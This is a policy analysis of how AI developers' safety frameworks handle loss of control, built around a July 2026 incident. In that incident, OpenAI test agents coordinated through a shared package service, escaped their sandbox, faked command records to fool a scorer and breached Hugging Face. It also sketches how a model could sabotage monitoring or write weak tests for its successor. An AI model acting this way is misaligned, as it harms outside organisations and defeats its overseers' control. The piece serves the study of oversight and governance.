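Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the most direct coverage of evading oversight. Meta looks for failures of the controls that many catastrophes would have to get past, rather than trying to list every catastrophe a model might cause. It currently focuses on the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and monitor it in operation. If a model could substantially contribute to disabling or evading its monitors, Meta would rate it High and could deploy it only after safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta says loss of control is about as likely in internal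 deployment as in any other kind.

But if the model doesn't interfere with its monitors, these scenarios don't cover its skill at obtaining resources. Meta's definition of loss of control includes losing the ability to contain a model or shut it down, but Meta doesn't currently count either among the two failures it tests for. Its cyber category might help, because it includes large-scale fraud and lists opening accounts and moving money automatically among the relevant abilities, but it wouldn't cover a model that earns its money honestly.

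The next table shows what each framework requires if the same model gains one more ability. It leaves out practices OpenAI has announced outside its framework.

| Developer | The model reaches a cyber threshold | The model can evade basic monitoring | The model reaches an AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, misuse safeguards, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | Nothing while it is below High in every category | Security, and possibly a misalignment report |
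| Anthropic | No such threshold | Coverage in Risk Reports, if the model is important enough | Plans for extensive logging, alignment tests and outside review |
| Google | Security, and safeguards for external use only | Risk assessment, and approval of high-risk internal use | Stronger security and a safety case |
| Meta | Safeguards before deployment | Safeguards before deployment, including internal use | Safeguards, if development outpaces safety testing |

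If the overlap argument were right, the cyber and research columns would contain strong safeguards against the model itself. The only clear examples are OpenAI's cyber requirements below the Critical level and Google's and Anthropic's measures for very advanced research models. The monitoring column has useful entries for Anthropic, Google and Meta because those companies wrote separate provisions for misalignment or loss of control, the kind of commitment that would be redundant under the overlap argument.

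### Harm that needs no break-in

Cyber and security commitments best cover the risk of a model escaping by force. A model that has to defeat hardened defences to reach its weights, or that can survive only by attacking well-protected companies, will probably reach a cyber threshold before it can escape. Good weight security makes escape harder, and also protects against theft by people. Stein-Perlman's complaint that OpenAI's High threshold requires "automating" attacks matters less for escape than for misuse, because a model could greatly help human criminals before it could automate their work, but an escaping model has to do the work itself.

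Some harms don't require the model to break in anywhere:

- Sabotage with granted access: a model reviewing changes to the monitoring system approves one that stops the system from recording certain actions.
- Deception in safety research: a model asked to write tests for its successor chooses ones it expects the successor to pass, and reports that they are demanding.
- Misuse of legitimate permissions: a model with a budget for cloud computing uses part of it to run an agent that nobody asked for.

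None of these three takes unusual hacking skill, and a mediocre AI researcher could do them all. Weight security wouldn't prevent them, because none involves moving the weights.

Someone who thinks the other commitments already cover these risks could reply that these acts are not catastrophes. Human engineers approve bad code and write weak tests all the time, and their colleagues usually catch the mistakes. On this view, a model would need some further ability to turn a gap in the logs into thousands of deaths, and the company would notice when the model crossed the threshold for that ability.

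That reply is persuasive for the misused cloud budget, but much less so for the tests. Developers detect dangerous abilities with tests and monitoring, so a model that weakens either can prevent its company from noticing that a later model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic warns that once research is highly automated, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, so it recommends that developers consider whether the evidence has been manipulated. The problem can begin earlier, as soon as a company lets a model write safety tests that nobody checks carefully.

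To cover these cases, a commitment could depend on what a model has access to. Anthropic's threshold and Google's rule on high-risk internal use already do this in part. Access is also much easier to measure than scheming. A company can list which models can change its monitoring code, write its safety tests or spend its money, and require a second reviewer for each. OpenAI could start by requiring misalignment safeguards for any model it uses internally at large scale, whether or not the model is good at hacking.

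## What did the 2026 incidents show about the frameworks' scope?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The incident is the best evidence so far on whether developers' frameworks cover containment, because the agents harmed a real company and both OpenAI and outside investigators published long accounts of it.

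### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so that they wouldn't lower the scores. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended each to work alone, but they could all use the same service for installing software packages.

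According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began misusing that service two months earlier, during training unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't open, so it tried to reach them through the service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and left their own, using the service as a message board.

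| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another, then reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the shared service | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service and caused an outage | Took the service offline, blocked the known routes and resumed tests |
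| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, regained internet access and found Hugging Face users' credentials | Did not intervene |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not intervene; Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator rights over a computing cluster | Responded to an alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests |

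At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to one computing cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models on 20 July, while investigating the alert about its own systems, and disclosed this a day later.

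In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and had never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released.

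Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

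Agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

### Which commitment applied?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied in principle, since OpenAI already treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. The most relevant requirement was safeguards against misalignment, which apply once a model is deployed internally at large scale. The framework doesn't settle whether these tests met that threshold. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in them, but a test isn't obviously a deployment, and only a small number of staff used the internal model.

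OpenAI had already argued for a narrow reading of this requirement. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, describes a February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach High in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had skipped the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

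The framework lists no such condition, but if OpenAI's reading is right, the framework's main protection against a model that hacks on its own initiative depends on long-range autonomy, an ability for which it sets no threshold. A concrete drawback of demoting long-range autonomy to a research category is that OpenAI can decide a model lacks it without having to show that the model falls below a published threshold. It would be hard to argue that the models in the July incident lacked this ability, since many of the agents ran for several days.

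OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, "irrespective of deployment plans". Critical was therefore the only level that plainly covered the behaviour of a model still in testing.

OpenAI finds out whether a model has reached Critical partly by running tests like ExploitGym with some of its protections off. Safeguards that begin only after the results are in can't protect those tests.

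### Had the model reached Critical?

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, critics claimed that the model had already crossed that line. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan that the internal model seemed to have met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this, and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards before continuing. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion. He pointed out that the model had operated independently over a weekend, trying different lines of attack and combining several previously unknown flaws.

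OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. A month later, OpenAI summarized its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which called the incident a "warning shot" but didn't say whether the model was Critical.

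Johnson acknowledged some doubt about whether the Critical threshold for finding and exploiting unknown flaws had been met. The threshold requires flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face were severe enough. The agents also broke into only a few organisations' systems, which may not count as "many".

A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. This criterion fits the incident better. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", so it is hard to argue that the targets were poorly defended. Someone could still object that the agents started from credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, or that hundreds of agents together did what no single agent could. The first objection has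 some force, although finding a careless user is a normal part of real attacks. The second is weaker, because anyone with access to a model and enough computing power can run hundreds of copies.

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof. By that standard, the July model should probably have counted as Critical too, since it's hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled out such capabilities after the attack.

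The rating would have mattered because OpenAI had promised to halt development at Critical. By 25 July it had partly done so, stopping all training and use of the internal model and of models derived from it. But it was responding to a breach and didn't say that the framework required this, so outsiders can't tell whether the commitment belatedly prompted the halt or played no part.

### What OpenAI changed in August

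On 18 August, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored all training and inference (running a trained model) that involved tools, and this gap included the ExploitGym tests. In those tests, an unreleased model with permission to write attack code and with its usual filters off got less scrutiny than a coding assistant used by OpenAI's own staff.

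OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. For Astra, OpenAI extended its mandatory monitoring from training and evaluations to all use with tools. This monitoring uses compute equal to 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is less than a fifth of all the company's computing, and the percentage varies widely between workloads.

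OpenAI also said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", with safeguards in both training and deployment. This is close to an admission that the old scope was too narrow. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company presented the changes as part of a broader tightening as models improve, not just as a reaction to the breach.

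OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. If these rules had existed in June, the on-call staff who allowed the test to continue might have had to refer the decision to someone who knew about the message board seen in May.

### Breaches and misbehaviour elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations. Constantin reports that three Claude models were involved and that the evaluations were misconfigured. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold that such a breach could trigger. Meta then disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system. A configuration error by an independent testing company had given that model internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity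 risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber testing, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Its figures are useful because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

In September OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour, along with a new procedure for deciding which cases to disclose. The Indian Express describes one from October 2025, in which a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it. In another, from April 2026, a group of agents was meant to use only local files, but one agent uploaded files to the public internet because the group was struggling to share them locally. In August, an unreleased version of Astra gave itself instructions to ignore its developer's rules.

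These cases did not require advanced hacking skills, so a cyber threshold would probably miss them. Several were still containment failures because the models put material outside the boundary their developer had set.

OpenAI had also not disclosed that agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI explained this by saying the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The new procedure, which is meant to cover cases like this, lets employees flag possible incidents, but OpenAI's own safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose them.

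### Too narrow, or badly applied?

The strongest evidence that OpenAI applied its safeguards badly is how many chances to act it missed. Staff saw forbidden internet access in late May, traced an alert to the message board in late June, and found an administrator-level compromise in early July. Tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The leaders in charge of the July response didn't understand what the message board meant, although another team had seen activity on it weeks earlier. Widening a framework's scope doesn't help if the people who see a problem can't report it to the people who can stop a test.

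OpenAI also had monitors that it didn't run on these tests. Constantin's explanation is that OpenAI had underestimated the model, which would be an error of judgement. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour, so the ones it had in early July might have done worse.

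But anyone who says that OpenAI misapplied its framework has to name a commitment it failed to carry out. The best candidate is the misalignment safeguards for High models, though OpenAI can argue that a test isn't a deployment. Another is the halt at Critical, but that depends on a rating that OpenAI hasn't given for this model. Much of what went wrong concerned internal practices that the framework left to the company's discretion, such as when to escalate an alert. That favours the view that the framework's scope was too narrow.

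The gap in the framework's scope was mostly in when its duties began. The framework already had a category for hacking, which is what the agents did, but its firmest duties began at deployment or at the Critical level. Adding an autonomy category with the same starting points would have left the same gap.

It is also unclear whether restoring the deleted 2023 thresholds would have prevented the attack. They covered models that could replicate in the wild or copy themselves past OpenAI's security, whereas these agents were trying to get test answers and details of a scorer. The old autonomy category might have led OpenAI to study sooner how its models behave when left to work for days, but that is speculation.

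A rule to isolate and monitor any model that can run code, whether in training, testing or use, would have applied from the first note on 12 May. Cyber thresholds were a poor substitute at that stage because the agents were trying to finish spreadsheets and find a protein file, and they built the first message board with credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software. OpenAI's research categories for long-range autonomy and for undermining safeguards described much of what followed, but neither required the company to monitor these runs.

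### Was it ordinary security engineering?

A more skeptical view is that the incident shows little about AI frameworks, because any competent security review would have objected to the setup. Thousands of untrusted programs shared one set of credentials and one service that could reach the internet. The breaches at Anthropic and Meta also began with misconfigured tests. Most of OpenAI's repairs are standard practice, including stronger isolation, fewer shared services and several independent layers of defence. OpenAI's technical report says that agent attacks "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

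This explains how the agents first got out, and it's a good reason not to treat every escape as evidence of a malicious model. It explains less of what happened next. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, the agents regained internet access within about a day of the tests restarting. An ordinary faulty program doesn't look for another way out after someone closes the first one. The agents also shared their discoveries, so hundreds of them could soon use a weakness that one had found.

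Security engineers plan for persistent human attackers, and the same methods work against models. But a company will use those defences in a routine test only if it has decided to treat its own model as a possible attacker. It can make that decision in advance by including a containment commitment in its framework. Otherwise, whoever configures the test has to decide, and that person may be thinking mainly about getting an accurate score.

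### What the incidents leave open about scheming

The agents tried to fool the automated scorer into accepting their answers, and wrote about this openly in their reasoning. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples they found were small trials of the technique. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people, such as a misleading description on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

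This overlaps with scheming, because the agents tried to look as if they were following the rules when they weren't. But they were trying to pass the test they had been given, and that aim needn't have lasted beyond it. The incident shows that a model can do serious harm without having a lasting hidden goal or behaving well in front of people while it waits for an opportunity. It isn't evidence of either in these models. A developer that waited for proof of scheming before isolating its models would have been unprepared for the July incident.

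The investigation could also have missed evidence of something worse. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done greater harm in other circumstances. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

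### Why the cases can't give a rate

ExploitGym was an unusually strong provocation. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products allow, and those agents were more likely to join the board. In a test built after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in its products, so a rate measured in one setting may be wrong by a factor of a hundred in another.

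The 700 attackers aren't independent cases either. Among the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, often because others already had. This suggests that such behaviour can spread quickly once agents can communicate, but it doesn't show how often an isolated agent would start it.

The UK institute's figures come closer to a rate. Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would overstate the share of runs affected, at 16%, because some runs had more than one action. The estimate applies only to those models in those cyber tests.

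Lists of incidents are even less informative. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These cases show that what happened in July was not isolated, but nobody knows how many runs they came from or how many similar cases went unnoticed. OpenAI warns that its own six reports are not evidence of how often such incidents happen. To estimate how common this behaviour is, outsiders would need developers to publish the incidents they found, the number of runs they monitored and how much their monitors tend to miss.

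## Should a lab keep commitments its rivals do not make?

Better isolation would have taken some of OpenAI's computing power and staff time in July 2026. A pause in development also weakens a company's position against competitors, which Anthropic gave in February as its main reason for ending its promise to pause even if competitors did not. Semafor reported an executive's remark that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

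### When a lone pause backfires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one company pauses to build safeguards while others carry on with weak ones, in its view, the least careful companies determine how fast AI develops. The company that paused can no longer do useful safety research or influence the field, so the world may end up less safe. Anthropic used to promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever others did, and it now thinks this was the wrong target. It concedes that no pause has yet had this effect, but thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for.

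Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic still refused to pause immediately on its own, because doing so would change who led the field without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. A credible slowdown would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic warned that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

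Whether a pause by one lab backfires depends on how the risk is divided among labs. Suppose two labs each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. If the first lab stops, the total falls to 5%, unless stopping makes the second lab more dangerous. The pause increases the total risk only if it pushes the second lab's chance above 9.75%, nearly double the original 5%.

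Suppose the first lab is much more careful, with a 1% chance against its rival's 8%. The combined chance is 8.9%, so a pause backfires if it raises the rival's chance by just one percentage point. The argument therefore works best for a company that is far safer than its rivals and whose presence makes them behave better. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of the safety gap or of the influence on rivals. The length of the pause also matters, because a rival gains much less from a six-week delay than from a two-year one.

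Another reason Anthropic gave for the change, in the post that introduced it, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that some of the safeguards it had expected to require for more advanced models may be impossible for one company to build. For example, the think tank RAND considers its highest standard for securing model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

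This shows that a company can't promise to have those safeguards by a certain date. But it can always pause, and under the old policy it would have waited until they were ready. The difficulty of building the safeguards is a reason to drop the promise to wait only if waiting while rivals continue does harm, so it depends on the argument about rivals.

### Promises that depend on competitors

For models that automate AI research, Anthropic recommends much more to the industry than it plans to do itself. It plans to log its critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and run systematic alignment tests. Under the standard it recommends for the industry, a developer would have to make a strong case that even a thief backed by a leading state couldn't use its model to cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to make the same case about its own staff, up to the chief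 executive, and about the model acting by itself.

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic makes three more promises that depend on its competitors. "Highly capable" models are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
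| Competitors have strong safeguards | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

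Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one serious competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic's argument is about. A single careless company would release Anthropic from the promise to match strong safeguards. The promise that applies when Anthropic leads also weakens as Anthropic keeps it, because delaying uses up its lead. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, so this promise would probably delay Anthropic by a few months at most.

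Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply and will have to use its judgement. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

OpenAI took the opposite approach in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards in a tracked category if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

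The difference matters most when nobody is sure what rivals are doing, because OpenAI's safeguards then stay in force but Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply. OpenAI's default is safer, although the company decides for itself whether it has met the conditions for relaxing its safeguards. The clause also covers only tracked categories, so it gives no protection against replication.

Anthropic makes it harder for itself to use competitors as an excuse. If it thinks the risk from the industry's models is high, and goes ahead partly because others would pose the danger anyway, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make its reasoning easier to criticise, but don't oblige it to stop if the reasoning is poor.

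### What the original promises achieved

In 2023, Anthropic hoped its policy would force it to treat safeguards as a condition of launching models and encourage competitors to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that crossing a threshold would create agreement about the risks, and that governments would by then help with safeguards too difficult for one company to implement alone.

Anthropic judged that it had succeeded with the first two. The policy pushed it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds were more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments also acted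 more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

Anthropic achieved both successes with promises it made before its rivals had made any. This suggests that a commitment can do some good even when only one company makes it. However, Anthropic could introduce these safeguards at a reasonable cost, so this history better supports promising affordable safeguards than promising a long pause.

The old policy also put pressure on Anthropic's staff, because a missing safeguard could block a launch. Anthropic hopes to keep some of this pressure with its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties (paid searches for flaws). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this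 work in October, nearly three months before the target date.

This is good evidence that a team can meet a public goal without the threat of a blocked launch. But Anthropic chose goals it considered achievable, and had moderate confidence in this one from the start. A harder test will come when a goal is late and a profitable model is ready. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back, but now it has to explain the missed goal. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

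GovAI analysts Williams and Freund preferred that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it won't keep. They are clearly right if those are the only options, but Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise and kept it, such as delaying training for up to three months while it finished specific security work. The argument about rivals is much weaker against a promise of that size.

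Some people may also have relied on the promise that Anthropic withdrew. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for a responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Anyone who joined because of the promise to pause had already taken the job when Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic can fairly reply that it always intended the policy to change, and that it published its reasons before reaching the levels where the promise would have been hardest to keep.

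Openly withdrawing the stronger promise was much better than quietly breaking it, but it still gives competitors less reason to believe Appendix A, which is meant to reassure them that Anthropic will match their caution. Amodei now says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice this and then stop.

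### An excuse for every developer?

Every developer can use Anthropic's argument. If each of three companies believes the others would continue without it, none of them pauses, even if all three would prefer that everyone pause. Each may also believe that it is the careful one, which makes pausing alone look most harmful.

Anthropic would accept much of this, since it describes the problem as one of collective action. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Conditional promises are a sensible way to begin cooperating, because a company that says "I will if you will" gives others a reason to go first. But they work only if companies can tell what their rivals are doing, which Anthropic expects to be difficult.

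Amodei's other answer is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He acknowledges that this works better for a leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better practices. He also considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

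A lone pause might also make cooperation easier. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. His proposal is for a country, and a single company has much less to offer in a negotiation. Still, Anthropic gives little weight in its argument to what a pause might persuade others to do.

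### Containment helps whatever rivals do

The argument about rivals is persuasive for some kinds of misuse. If another company offers an equally capable model without safeguards, criminals will use that one, and the careful company's safeguards won't prevent much harm.

Containment is different because each company's measures apply to its own models. Better isolation at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face in July even if every other lab had been careless. If two companies' agents escape and attack other organisations, each company could have prevented its own share of the damage.

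In the example of two labs with a 5% chance each, containment that halved the first lab's chance would lower the combined chance from 9.75% to about 7.4%. The first lab would still develop models, so its rival would gain little. A rival that ignored containment would save some money and time, but probably not enough to change who leads.

Monitoring takes extra computing power, and isolation can slow down researchers who need outside data or software. Restricted networks and careful logging partly offset these burdens by also protecting the company's model weights and research from theft.

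Anthropic's plans partly follow this distinction. Its logging of development work doesn't depend on what others do, but the industry recommendations are where it lists two safeguards against misaligned models: internal compartmentalisation and limits on what models may do. Anthropic has good reason not to guarantee that its models will never commit sabotage, because models may learn to manipulate tests. It could still promise to restrict what they can access.

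A containment commitment can still lead to a pause. A company that promises not to train a model until its isolation meets some standard has to wait if the isolation isn't ready. But engineers can finish that work in weeks or months, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to prove that a very capable model is aligned.

One company's containment cannot protect anyone from another company's model. Lifland thinks making the total risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an international agreement. A company can support such an agreement and secure its own systems in the meantime.

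### Anthropic's restraint in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the disclosure from an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. The company based its finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Its policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

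METR had reviewed Anthropic's earlier assessment using unpublished data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check the November finding either, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts for future models.

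Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This probably refers to the same finding. The finding makes Anthropic's own plans for automated research relevant, but it isn't enough to trigger the delays promised in Appendix A. For that, Anthropic would also need evidence that its competitors either were well behind or had strong safeguards. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

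On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He also said it had postponed early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, which had helped the company fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

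Anthropic took these steps voluntarily. Amodei presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants legislation because he doesn't think self-regulation is enough.

Anthropic's delay shows that a leading lab can tolerate waiting several weeks alone, even in a field where Amodei considers six weeks substantial. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI had also paused some of its training in August. A defender of Anthropic's current policy can say that it worked as intended, since the company slowed down without a promise that forced it to. But if companies can tolerate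 such delays when they choose them, they can probably promise delays of similar length in advance.

The restraint was limited, since Anthropic still released Mythos 5.2 and another new model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait far too short. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off, and even then the waits would add only 84 days.

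Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training begins. The October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably changed its schedule, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

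Steven Adler had made a similar point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious preventative controls. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could provide some of that verification by confirming when training starts and whether anyone uses a new model for capabilities research during the 14 days. Mowshowitz says labs haven't given such evaluators the full employee-like access promised to them, so Anthropic would first have to let them see the relevant records.

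## May a lab still leave these risks out under the law?

Amodei wants legislation to back up Anthropic's voluntary steps. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already require the largest developers to consider the possibility that a model escapes human control. But developers still decide which abilities are too dangerous and, for the most part, what to do about them.

### California enforces a company's own promises

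SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains no definition of loss of control. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

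- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This covers autonomy and containment risks, and the level of harm is much lower than in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

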